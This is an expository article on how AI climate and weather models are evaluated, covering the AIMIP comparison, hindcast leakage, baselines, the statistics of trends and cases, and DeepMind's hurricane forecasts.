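Henn and colleagues first scored the average climate. They treated the training period and the test decade separately. For each grid cell $i$, they averaged the simulation over the period and subtracted the ERA5 average for the same years to get the bias $b_i$. They then combined the cells into a root mean square bias,

$$\text{RMSB} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i b_i^2}$$

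where $w_i$ is the cell's share of the Earth's surface. Because the averaging comes first, a model pays no penalty for putting a storm on the wrong day.

Over the training period, most of the AI models had a lower RMSB than CM4. *Introducing AIMIP* (Brian Henn, 2026) reports that the best of them halved the error in near-surface air temperature and similar fields. The largest temperature errors were over land and sea ice, which is unsurprising because the experiment supplies sea temperatures. Errors in tropical rainfall varied in sign and position from model to model. Chance does not explain the errors, because the five runs of any one model usually differed by much less than its bias.

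Most models were too cold in the test decade, 2015–2024, which suggests that they missed some of the warming. Relative to their own averages for 1979–2014, NeuralGCM, both ArchesWeather models and DLESyM followed the decade's higher temperatures fairly well, while ACE2.1, MD-1.5 and cBottle stayed too cool. ACE2.1 and MD-1.5 did not reproduce even the training period's warming well, though CM4 did. Ten years is a short time for estimating a trend, so the 36-year training period gives firmer evidence. Most AI models also underestimated trends in other variables to some degree.

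The models largely failed to reproduce the rainfall trend in ERA5, which shows rain increasing in the central Pacific and decreasing in the subtropics. This failure is hard to interpret because ERA5's rainfall trends do not fully match those in observational datasets. A model that missed the trend might be wrong, or it might have avoided an error in ERA5.

Henn and colleagues think that ACE2.1 missed the warming because it had no carbon dioxide input. The earlier ACE2 had that input and reproduced the warming in a similar experiment. The explanation is plausible, but Ai2 made several other changes between the two versions. ACE2 trained on data from 1940 to 2020 (Pallotta, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*), whereas ACE2.1 trained on only 30 years, from 1979 to 2008. Ai2 also changed part of the network and how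 the model calculates near-surface temperature, the variable that showed the weak trend.

The ban alone can't explain the weak trends either, since NeuralGCM and the ArchesWeather models followed the warming without carbon dioxide. The second referee suspects that the models with weak trends made less use of sea temperatures in training. Training ACE2.1 once with carbon dioxide and once without, but otherwise the same way, would show how much the ban affected its results.

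For the El Niño test, Henn and colleagues fitted a line in each grid cell,

$$x_t = a + \beta N_t + e_t$$

where $x_t$ is the local temperature or rainfall in month $t$, $N_t$ is a standard index of sea temperature in the central Pacific, and $e_t$ is whatever the line does not explain. If $\beta$ is 0.5 for temperature, the place tends to be half a degree warmer when the index is one degree higher. The AI models' values of $\beta$ were close to those from ERA5, and most models had slightly smaller errors than CM4. MD-1.5 did somewhat worse than the other AI models.

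This test is easier than it may sound, because the experiment gives every model the Pacific warming of each El Niño. Pallotta and colleagues left El Niño out of their own detailed assessment for that reason, though they confirmed that ACE2 and NeuralGCM matched the Pacific index with correlations above 0.95. AIMIP tested how the atmosphere responds once the Pacific has warmed, so a model could pass and still be unable to produce an El Niño when joined to a simulated ocean.

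The last of the historical tests measured how much the weather varies from day to day. Henn and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of daily values around each model's own monthly averages for 1979. For most variables, the AI models varied too little, typically by 2 to 10 percent, whereas CM4 often varied too much. ArchesWeatherGen was generally closest to ERA5. Some of the shortfall over the oceans may come from the experiment itself, since sea temperatures interpolated between months are smoother than real ones. Rainfall, however, varied too much over most wet regions in CM4 and in every AI model that supplied daily values except DLESyM. MD-1.5 was left out of this test because it runs in monthly steps.

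### What happened when the seas were warmer

AIMIP also asked for the same simulations with every sea surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer and the sea ice unchanged. No observations exist to check the results against, but physics-based models agree on the broad pattern. Air over the sea warms about as much as the water, and the land warms more, partly because it has less moisture to evaporate. CM4 produced this pattern in its 4-degree run, the only one available.

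The AI models disagreed far more here than in any of the historical tests. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to CM4. The ArchesWeather models warmed more evenly, without the extra warming over land. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 warmed too little over the sea and cooled over land, which Henn and colleagues call implausible. The rainfall responses varied similarly, although most models produced more rain in the tropical belts where winds converge, as CM4 does.

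Part of the disagreement may come from how developers applied the warming. A map of sea temperatures has no values over land, but many networks need a number in every cell. Developers handled this in different ways, so the "4-degree" experiment was not the same for every model.

| Model | Sea temperature input over land | Did the group warm it too? | Land temperature in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
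| NeuralGCM-HRD | None needed; separate land inputs | Not applicable | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the ocean to the east and west | Yes | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Long-term average | No | Warms, without extra warming |
| cBottle-1.3 | 290 kelvin (17°C) everywhere | No | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Long-term average, with a marker for missing data | No | Cools |
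| ACE2.1-ERA5 | None needed; the model's own surface temperature | Not applicable | Cools |

For a tropical coast where the sea is at 28°C, cBottle's input in the 4-degree run was 32°C for the sea and the usual 17°C for the land beside it, a sharper contrast than any in its training data. DLESyM received warmer values on both sides of the coast. Its developers supply a map of land and sea that encourages the network to ignore the values over land but doesn't force it to, so DLESyM may have warmed the land partly because its input was warmer there. NeuralGCM-HRD's input wasn't warmed over land, so its result is better evidence that a model can extrapolate.

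The filling method can't fully explain why land warmed in some models and cooled in others. The ArchesWeather models also kept their land values fixed, yet their land warmed. ACE2.1 needed no filled-in values, and its land cooled. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors must matter too, such as how sensitive each network is to a change that covers the whole globe. Rerunning DLESyM without warming its land values, and cBottle with warmer ones, would help separate the causes.

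Schmidt, who describes the responses as "very diverse and mostly unreliable", suggests another cause. The atmosphere usually changes little from one step to the next, so a network can do well in training by predicting little change. After a sudden warming of the sea, it may then keep the air temperature close to its old value. This could explain why ACE2.1 warmed too little over the sea, but it doesn't explain cBottle's response, because cBottle doesn't work from a previous step.

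In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) had already tested earlier versions of three of these models with seas 2 degrees warmer and found that they also struggled to extrapolate.

### The referees' objections

In mid-November 2026 the AIMIP paper was still under review at the journal *Geoscientific Model Development*. An editor had objected in June that some of the code and data were not in permanent archives, and accepted the authors' corrections a month later. One anonymous referee recommended major revisions in August, and the other called the paper ready for publication in October. By mid-November Henn and colleagues had not posted a reply to either referee.

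The critical report, *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"* (2026), objects first that the project has no single scientific question. AIMIP aims to establish a common format, measure the current state of the field, test how models respond to altered ocean conditions, and find out how a model's architecture affects its behaviour. Each of these aims calls for a different experiment. The objection matters a great deal for the question about architecture, but less for AIMIP as a survey of the field, which is mostly what the original AMIP was too.

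The referee concludes that AIMIP compares complete modelling systems and cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Isolating it would require changing the architecture and keeping everything else the same, but the AIMIP models also differ in their time steps, training years, variables and methods of producing the output. For example, ACE2.1 and DLESyM gave opposite results for land when the seas were warmer, and nobody can tell which of their many differences was responsible.

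The two ArchesWeather models come closest to a controlled comparison because they share a network design and training data. ArchesWeather produces one best estimate, while ArchesWeatherGen draws random samples. ArchesWeatherGen had more realistic daily variability, as one would expect if training on squared error smooths the weather. Random sampling did not fix the lack of extra warming over land, which both models shared.

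The referee also points out that DLESyM broke the training rule. Its group submitted an existing model that had been trained on data up to June 2016, which included 18 months of the ten-year test period. Those months include the peak of the strong 2015–16 El Niño, which could help DLESyM especially in the El Niño test. But removing DLESyM would not change the main finding about trends, since NeuralGCM and the ArchesWeather models also followed the warming of the test decade.

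The claim that AI models beat a physics-based one faces a more serious objection. It rests on a single run of one physics-based model, CM4. The comparison also treats ERA5 as the truth, and the AI models were trained on ERA5 while CM4 was not. An AI model that copied an error in ERA5 would score better than a physics-based model that got the same thing right. A lower error therefore shows closer agreement with ERA5, but not necessarily better physics or a better projection.

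An evaluation from Lawrence Livermore helps with both parts of this objection, although it does not use the AIMIP simulations. Pallotta and colleagues tested the earlier ACE2 and three earlier versions of NeuralGCM against many physics-based CMIP6 models. ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM had errors comparable to those of the CMIP6 models for most variables. This result may overstate the AI models' skill, because the evaluation covers 1981–2013, a period within ACE2's training data, and uses ERA5 as the reference for most variables. PCMDI's *AIMIP (PROTOTYPE)* page offers interactive plots based on the team's analyses.

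Pallotta and colleagues compared the models' rainfall with data from the Global Precipitation Climatology Project, which combines satellite and rain gauge measurements. ACE2's map of average rainfall had a correlation of 0.93 with the observed map and a typical error of 0.80 millimetres a day, though it was too wet in the tropical rain belts. ACE2 had learned its rainfall from ERA5, so its good score against another dataset is evidence that it did more than copy ERA5's mistakes. A version of NeuralGCM that calculates rainfall from the water budget had a correlation of only 0.63 and a typical error of 2.60 millimetres a day, even though it was trained partly on satellite measurements of rain.

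The Livermore tests also show that long simulations can still fail. Only three runs of that NeuralGCM version remained stable to the end of 2014, and no run of another version, which predicts rainfall directly, lasted that long. Bretherton had asked AIMIP participants to report how long their models ran before breaking down, because such failures are useful information. All eight published entries completed the experiment, but they may be more stable than the average AI climate model, since a group whose model kept breaking down would have had little to submit.

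The referee also notes that AIMIP lists extremes among its targets but mostly measures the overall size of daily variations. A model could get that right and still produce too few heat waves, or heat waves that end too soon. The results so far support the narrower claim that, given observed sea conditions, several AI models closely reproduce the average climate in ERA5, along with the main effects of El Niño. The finding that the models disagree about warmer seas also stands, because cooling over land is implausible whichever model is used for comparison. The cause of the disagreement is still unknown, and the referee asks the authors to document what change each model actually received.

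### The organiser as a competitor

Ai2 led AIMIP and entered ACE2.1. Five people are credited with helping to design the comparison, and all of them except Koldunov also worked on one of the models. Henn trained and ran ACE2.1 and also evaluated all the entries. The 2025 specification had listed volunteers from Boston University, Oxford and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research to help with the evaluation, but they are not among the paper's authors.

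The results show no obvious favouritism. ACE2.1 was among the weakest models on warming trends and on land temperatures under warmer seas, and Henn and colleagues report both failures plainly. Outsiders can also check the analysis by recomputing the scores. The original plan was to open the archive to other researchers only after a journal accepted the paper, but Ai2 released the data in May 2026, and the evaluation code is also public. Outsiders still can't establish whether a developer looked at the test decade while choosing between versions of a model.

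Ai2 has since announced, in *Ai2 and Google collaborate on a new generation of climate models* (2026), that it will develop NeuralGCM+, which will add an ocean to Google's NeuralGCM. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, is providing several million dollars over three years. Ai2 acknowledges that models trained only on historical data struggle with future climates. It hopes NeuralGCM will do better because its network handles only local processes in each column of air, which is simpler than learning how the whole atmosphere evolves. If Ai2 also leads a second phase of AIMIP, it will be evaluating a model that it built with another entrant's code and money.

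## How should a test against past events be set up?

The outcomes of a hindcast are known in advance, so they can reach the model before the test does. AIMIP relied on its participants not to use the test decade. Five precautions make a hindcast harder to spoil, by accident or on purpose:

1. Freeze the model before testing it, including every program that prepares its input or processes its output.
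2. List all the data that influenced the model, whether through training, tuning or the choice between versions.
3. Hold out an unbroken stretch of time, not randomly chosen days.
4. Score simple baselines on the same events.
5. Count the independent cases, which are usually far fewer than the forecasts.

WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's hurricane model, shows how many parts of a forecasting system a test needs to freeze and list. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages of training. The early stages used ERA5 data that ended in January 2018, later ones added records of past cyclones, and the last switched to ECMWF's operational analyses. Taking 2018 as the model's cut-off would miss the later data. The forecasts also depend on the tracker, a separate program that turns the network's maps into storm positions and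 wind speeds. DeepMind replaced the tracker on 25 September 2025, in the middle of the hurricane season. The network stayed the same, but forecasts of intensity improved noticeably and forecasts of storm size improved a great deal. Rerunning the whole season with the new tracker therefore makes the model look better than it was for the forecasters who used it in August. Alet and colleagues report the live results and the reruns separately.

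### Why the held-out period should be a block

Suppose a developer trains on a random 90 percent of days and tests on the rest. Most test days will then have a training day on either side, and the weather on neighbouring days is similar. Let $r$ be the correlation between one day's temperature anomaly (its departure from normal for the date) and the next day's. In the simplest case, where each day depends only on the day before, a weighted sum of the two neighbouring days explains a share

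$$\frac{2r^2}{1+r^2}$$

of the variation on the day between them. With $r = 0.8$ that is 78 percent, and it takes no knowledge of how weather works. If the nearest training days were ten days away on each side, the same trick would explain about 2 percent. A large network can exploit the similarity by memorising the training days and treating each test day as a near copy.

A ten-day gap between training and test data is too short for a climate test because some parts of the climate change slowly. Soil can stay dry for months, and an El Niño can last about a year. If a model trains on one half of an El Niño, its training data contain much of the information about the other half. Developers should therefore hold out whole years, preferably several in a row, and leave a gap between the training and test years if they can spare the data. Even then, an input that rises steadily, such as carbon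 dioxide, can reveal the date.

Information can also leak through routine data preparation. Before training, developers usually subtract each variable's long-term average and divide by its typical variation. If they calculate the average from all the years, including the test years, it reflects some of the warming the model is supposed to predict.

### Choosing between versions uses up data

Developers rarely test a single model. Suppose they train 20 equally good versions, each with a true error of 1.00. The test period is short, so the measured errors scatter around 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of the 20 will have a measured error of about 0.91. The developers will report a 9 percent improvement, which will disappear when they test the model on later years. Using the test years to choose a version is a form of training, even though no version was trained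 on those years directly.

The usual remedy is to split the record into three. Developers fit the model on the training years, choose between versions on the validation years, and use the test years only once, at the end. ACE2's developers checked the model's climate after each pass through the data, which is sound as long as the years they checked count as validation years.

A whole field can use up a test period in the same way. WeatherBench 2 scores models mainly on the weather of 2020. Each developer may keep that year out of training and tuning, but researchers copy the designs that did well on it and drop the ones that did badly. After several rounds of this, researchers have chosen the designs they all use partly by their 2020 scores, so that year is no longer an independent test of those designs.

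### Can data used for tuning also confirm a model?

Climate scientists call it double counting when someone tunes a model to fit observations and then cites the fit as evidence for the model. In 2020 Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described how developers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg had tuned their climate model to match the warming observed since the nineteenth century. The developers adjusted the model's clouds until doubling carbon dioxide produced about 3 degrees of warming, because that value would allow the match. The model does match the observed warming, but this can't count as a successful prediction because the developers tuned the model to do it.

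Some philosophers go further and demand fresh data in general. John Worrall, for instance, argues that observations used to set a parameter cannot support the theory behind it, since other observations would simply have led to another setting. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl rejected this demand in 2013, in a paper on the calibration of climate models. They start from Bayes' rule, under which observations support a hypothesis to the extent that it made them probable. The rule doesn't ask whether anyone used the observations for tuning. For a base model $M$ with possible settings $M_1, \dots, M_k$, the probability of the data $D$ is

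$$P(D \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(M_i \mid M)\,P(D \mid M_i)$$

Here $P(M_i \mid M)$ is how plausible setting $i$ was before anyone looked at the data. Suppose model A has only one possible setting, which gives the data a probability of 0.9. Model B has ten equally plausible settings, one of which gives the data a probability of 0.9 while the other nine give 0.1. B's average probability is 0.18. The data therefore favour B's best setting over each of its others by nine to one, but favour A over B by five to one. This uses the same observations both to tune B and as evidence against it, without objectionable double counting.

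Mathias Frisch defended the preference for fresh data in 2015. He argued that modellers can often tune a model to match the record even if it represents the underlying processes wrongly, so the match is weak evidence of how the model will do in future. But under Steele and Werndl's formula, too, a good fit counts for less when the model is flexible. The two sides disagree about whether fresh data are special in themselves or only a convenient guard against flexibility.

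This difference can matter for a physics-based model with a dozen adjustable parameters. Modellers can run many settings and see how many fit. If only a narrow range of settings reproduces the energy balance, and those settings also produce realistic rainfall, the agreement is evidence for the model even though the modellers used all the data.

That argument is much weaker for a neural network with millions of parameters. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned every label even though there was no pattern to find. A network's close fit to its training data is therefore almost no evidence that it has found a pattern that will hold elsewhere. Steele and Werndl's calculation is also impractical here, because nobody can say how plausible each combination of millions of parameter values was before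 training. Testing the network on data that its developers held back avoids the calculation by measuring directly how well the network predicts new data. It is also a better test than counting parameters, which would count against the many very large networks that do predict new data well.

The risk of overfitting grows where examples are scarce. ERA5 from 1979 to January 2018 contains about 57,000 six-hourly states of the atmosphere, but only some of them include a hurricane, which occupies a small part of the state. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that DeepMind's newer, larger model has slightly but consistently lower average errors in cyclone track and intensity than its predecessor. But its ensemble tends to have too narrow a range of storm intensities and sizes, and the developers suspect that the model may have overfitted the cyclone data.

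### Simple baselines

An error of 300 kilometres in a five-day hurricane forecast means little until one knows how well somebody could do with almost no information. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares every forecast with a baseline that knows how past storms behaved and what the present storm is doing, such as where it is heading, but nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. It expresses the comparison as skill,

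$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

where $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ the forecast's. A skill of zero means that the forecast was no better than the baseline.

The 2025 Atlantic season shows why this helps. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in NHC's *Forecast Verification Report* that the centre's five-day forecasts of wind speed were off by an average of 20.4 knots, 50 percent more than in the previous five years. The baseline's error rose 90 percent, because the season produced three Category 5 hurricanes and many storms that strengthened suddenly. NHC's skill relative to the baseline therefore rose from 32 to 46 percent, although someone who looked only at its errors would have concluded that its forecasters were getting worse.

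The baseline is only a rough gauge of difficulty. From 1990 to 2009, its average annual error accounted for 67 percent of the variation in NHC's one-day track error, but only 23 percent at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the baseline less useful for a single storm than for a season.

A baseline can also show that a complicated model was unnecessary. In 2025 Björn Lütjens and colleagues examined ClimateBench, a test for emulators that turn emissions into maps of climate change. They compared ClimaX, a neural network with about 100 million parameters, with a linear regression that scales a fixed map of local changes with global temperature. The regression did better on three of the four variables, including temperature and rainfall. Each benchmark target was an average of only three simulations, and the networks had partly fitted the chance variations that remained. With averages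 of 50 simulations, a network could beat the regression on rainfall, but not on temperature.

### How many independent cases are there?

NHC issues a new forecast every six hours, so one long-lived hurricane can supply dozens of cases with similar errors. WP-MIP reduced this problem by spacing its forecasts three days apart. Alet and colleagues instead draw a new set of whole storms at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between two models. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the result depends on which storms happened to occur. Drawing individual forecasts would make the result look far more certain than it is.

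The number of independent cases in a dataset depends on the question. The 57,000 states in ERA5 give a network thousands of fairly independent examples of how tomorrow's weather follows from today's, but perhaps ten El Niños and only one example of how the climate responds to rising greenhouse gases.

Temperature trends make the problem concrete. Suppose annual temperatures scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 K (a difference of one kelvin is one degree Celsius), and that each year's departure from the line is independent of the others. The 95 percent interval for a trend estimated from $n$ years extends on either side by

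$$t_{n-2}\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

in kelvin per year, where $t_{n-2}$ is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. For ten years the multiplier is 2.31 and the result is about 0.025 K per year, or ±0.25 K per decade. For 36 years, the length of AIMIP's training period, the multiplier is 2.03 and the interval shrinks to about ±0.03 K per decade. The record is 3.6 times as long and the trend almost eight times as precise, because a longer record contains more years and also spreads them further apart.

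If the world is warming by 0.2 K per decade, a trend estimated from AIMIP's ten-year test period could easily fall anywhere between a slight cooling and a warming of 0.45 K per decade, so a model with no warming might pass. The real uncertainty is larger, because a warm year tends to follow a warm year. With a correlation of 0.3 between departures from the trend in successive years, the ten-year interval widens to about ±0.35 K per decade.

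There are two ways to get more information from a short test period. The first is to compare averages instead of trends, as Henn and colleagues did when they measured each model's test decade against its own 1979–2014 average. The midpoints of the two periods are 23 years apart, so warming of 0.2 K per decade should produce a difference of 0.46 K, with a 95 percent interval of only about ±0.07 K under the same assumptions. However, this comparison depends partly on the training years. The second is to subtract ERA5 from the simulation before fitting a line. The AIMIP models receive the observed sea temperatures, so they share most of their warm and cold years with ERA5, and the subtraction largely removes these. If this halves the scatter around the line, it also halves the trend's 95 percent interval.

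### How old climate projections turned out

Held-out years protect against training on the answers, but a model's designers still know roughly how the climate turned out in those years. Projections published decades ago don't have this weakness. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observations up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. After the team accounted for differences between assumed and actual forcing, the number rose to 14.

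To separate errors in a model from errors in the emissions it was given, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing. They expressed it as an implied transient climate response,

$$\text{TCR} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ the change in forcing over the same years, and $F_{2\times}$ the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. The invented figures below show how it works. The last column gives the ratio $\Delta T/\Delta F$.

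| | Forcing per decade (W/m²) | Warming per decade (K) | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Projection A | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Projection B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Projection C | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

A and B both predicted 50 percent too much warming. A's model responded correctly to a scenario that did not come true, while B used the right scenario but its model was too sensitive. C got the temperature exactly right because two errors cancelled, so a comparison of temperatures alone would have ranked it first. James Hansen's 1988 projection resembles A. Its middle scenario warmed too fast, mostly because it assumed higher concentrations of methane and chlorofluorocarbons than actually occurred.

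Fourteen of the 17 projections matched observations, which is good evidence that physics-based models can project global average temperature. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the projections share much of their physics and were all tested against the same period. Some of the uncertainty intervals are also wide, and a projection published in 2007 could be checked against at most eleven years of observations. The correction relies on estimates of past forcing, and the cooling effect of industrial haze is still uncertain. The study does not cover rainfall, regional climate or extremes.

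No AI climate model is old enough for such a test. Developers could prepare for one now by archiving frozen models that take forcings as inputs. In 2045, anyone could run those models with the forcings that had occurred by then, which would be a more direct test than dividing one published number by another.

### Forecasts issued before the storm

Weather forecasters can test a model on live forecasts without waiting decades for the results. A forecast issued in advance rules out training on the outcome, and it exposes the model to working conditions that a hindcast can leave out. Alet and colleagues start the tracker in their hindcasts from best-track data, the carefully revised record that analysts compile after a storm. A live forecast has to start from quick estimates made during the storm, and it has to arrive on time. NHC issues its noon forecast (Greenwich time) three hours later,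 but the noon run of the main US physics-based model takes about four hours. Forecasters therefore use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position, and NHC scores it in that form. One referee of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), who had independently evaluated DeepMind's live forecasts, called live forecasting "significantly harder" than the standard tests used in machine learning. DeepMind's model still beat existing models on intensity in that evaluation.

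DeepMind's model was tested on both past events and real-time forecasts. In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published hindcasts in which the model did better than leading physics-based models. A team at Colorado State University judged it at least as skilful as the best operational models and looked forward to confirming this on real-time forecasts. The table, based on data from Cangialosi and colleagues, shows the average errors of forecasts issued during the 2025 Atlantic season, with track errors converted to kilometres.

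| Forecast | Track error at 1, 3 and 5 days (km) | Wind speed error at 1, 3 and 5 days (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 164, 544, 794 | 13.7, 31.0, 37.3 |
| NHC official | 58, 151, 312 | 9.3, 14.6, 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 49, 123, 321 | 9.4, 14.6, 21.9 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 70, 190, 323 | 14.8, 29.6, 35.3 |
| US global physics-based model | 85, 238, 671 | 12.8, 25.8, 32.2 |
| HAFS-A, a US regional hurricane model | 84, 198, 334 | 10.7, 16.2, 21.8 |

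The live season confirmed the hindcast results for storm track. DeepMind's track error was 18 percent lower than NHC's at three days and about equal at five. On wind speed, it matched NHC and mostly beat the physics-based models, including HAFS-A, which NOAA built for hurricanes. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day track error was 22 percent lower than NHC's, but its three-day wind error was 23 percent higher, and the regional hurricane models also beat it on wind speed from 60 hours onwards.

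These figures come from few storms. The Atlantic had 13 in 2025, and DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first two. The 59 forecasts at five days cover fewer than eleven storms, because many don't last that long, so the small differences at that range are not meaningful. NHC's forecasters also began using AI models that season and could consult DeepMind's forecast before issuing their own, so the official forecast isn't purely human.

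NHC scores all the models on the same set of forecasts, so that none gains from being scored on easier storms. Alet and colleagues apply this rule by scoring only cases in which every model predicts a storm. The referee who had tested the live forecasts pointed out that a model that misses many storms but forecasts the obvious ones well would then look excellent. The referee asked for each model's hit rate, the share of real storms that it predicted at all.

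DeepMind's model kept its lead on track in the next season. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) reported preliminary figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model and beat NHC by as much as 30 percent at five days. On intensity it only matched NHC, and a weighted combination of models called HCCA did best. Part of the gap on track may be deliberate, because people plan evacuations around NHC's forecasts and NHC gives up some accuracy to keep them from jumping back and forth every six hours.

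A model can forecast one variable well and another badly. In 2025 ECMWF's AI model forecast storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but according to Lowry its intensity forecasts were worse than the baseline. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency of AI models to make storms too weak. ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. The developers already knew about the problem when they designed the correction, so a full season of live forecasts will be a stricter test. The correction so far applies only to ECMWF's single forecast, not to the ensemble.

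In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias struck Florida, and the AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based ones. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports preliminary figures from the company HurriLab in which the physics-based ensembles' track errors were more than double the five-year average. Those ensembles also predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late. But all the forecasts the models made for Isaias count as only one independent case.

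Many of the people who score DeepMind's model have also worked with the company. Cangialosi and Martinez, who led NHC's verification report, and Wallace Hogsett, who founded HurriLab, all co-authored the DeepMind article. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were recorded before the storms arrived, which leaves little room for favouritism, but an independent check is still worth having.

In a study published in *Geophysical Research Letters*, a team led by Brian Tang at the University at Albany tested DeepMind's hurricane model on 385 tropical cyclones around the world between June 2022 and May 2026. *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the model beat NOAA's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as human forecasters. It was as reliable as existing tools at predicting rapid intensification,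 when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) within 24 hours, and raised fewer false alarms. The team also found that the model tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, that its performance varied between ocean basins, and that its range of possible outcomes was too narrow.

The Albany study covers far more storms than any single season. If storms were independent and equally hard to predict, an average over its 385 storms would be about six times as precise as one over eleven. But DeepMind began publishing live forecasts only on 12 June 2025, so roughly three of the study's four years consist of hindcasts, and whether the earliest storms are a fair test depends on exactly where the training data stopped. The live seasons are a stricter test but include far fewer storms. DeepMind predicted track better than the physics-based models in both the Albany study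 and the live seasons, so that result is now hard to attribute to either leakage or a lucky season. The evidence on intensity is less settled, since the live results differ between the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific and the Albany study also found uneven performance across basins.

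## Why can the choice of score reverse a ranking?

Two teams can score the same forecasts and name different winners, even if neither makes a mistake. This happened in 2026 with record-breaking weather. One study found that a leading physics-based model beat AI models at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. Four later papers found that the ranking depended on which errors counted, which dataset the forecasts were checked against, and whether the AI models gave single values or probabilities. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the original study, co-wrote one of the four.

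### The finding about records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time.

For each calendar month and each grid cell on land outside Antarctica, the team found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. Any 2020 value beyond these extremes counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could set a heat record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heat wave can account for thousands of them.

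Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi had lower root mean square errors than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did for wind. But for record-breaking values alone, HRES had the lowest errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, with the largest gap in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a value exceeded the old record. Forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern.

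Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models extrapolate poorly, as if their output were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang called this an "implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". In a conference talk three days later, Zhang and colleagues limited the conclusion to deterministic AI models and said they were still evaluating probabilistic ones.

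### Why training on squared error produces an average

Suppose a forecaster has to name a single temperature $x$ for next Friday, when the actual temperature $Y$ is still uncertain. The expected squared error is

$$E[(x-Y)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (x - E[Y])^2$$

The first term is the variance of the temperatures that are still possible, which the forecaster cannot change. The second term is zero when $x$ equals their average. A network trained to reduce squared error therefore learns to predict the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible given its inputs.

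That average may be a temperature that nobody expects. If a town has a 30 percent chance of hot air arriving and bringing 40°C, and a 70 percent chance of staying at 30°C, the best forecast by squared error is 33°C. If the local record is 38°C, this forecast does not show the 30 percent chance of breaking it. Some AI models train on absolute error instead, which leads them to forecast the median, here 30°C.

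HRES instead simulates one way the weather could develop, so it would predict a temperature near either 30 or 40°C. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing HRES with a conditional mean confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The problem gets worse when evaluators look only at cases in which an extreme occurred. In a place where the temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 30°C and a standard deviation of 3°C, and where nobody can tell one day from another in advance, the ideal mean forecast is 30°C every day. About 2.3 percent of days are hotter than 36°C, and on those days this forecast has an average squared error of about 52. A forecast of 37.1°C every day, the average temperature of those hot days, has an error of about 1 on them. Over all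 days, the 30°C forecast has an error of 9 and the 37.1°C forecast has an error of about 60.

The second forecaster knows no more than the first and is badly wrong almost every day, but wins easily if only the hot days count. In 2017 Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this the forecaster's dilemma. Forecasters who know they will be checked only after a disaster do best by always predicting one.

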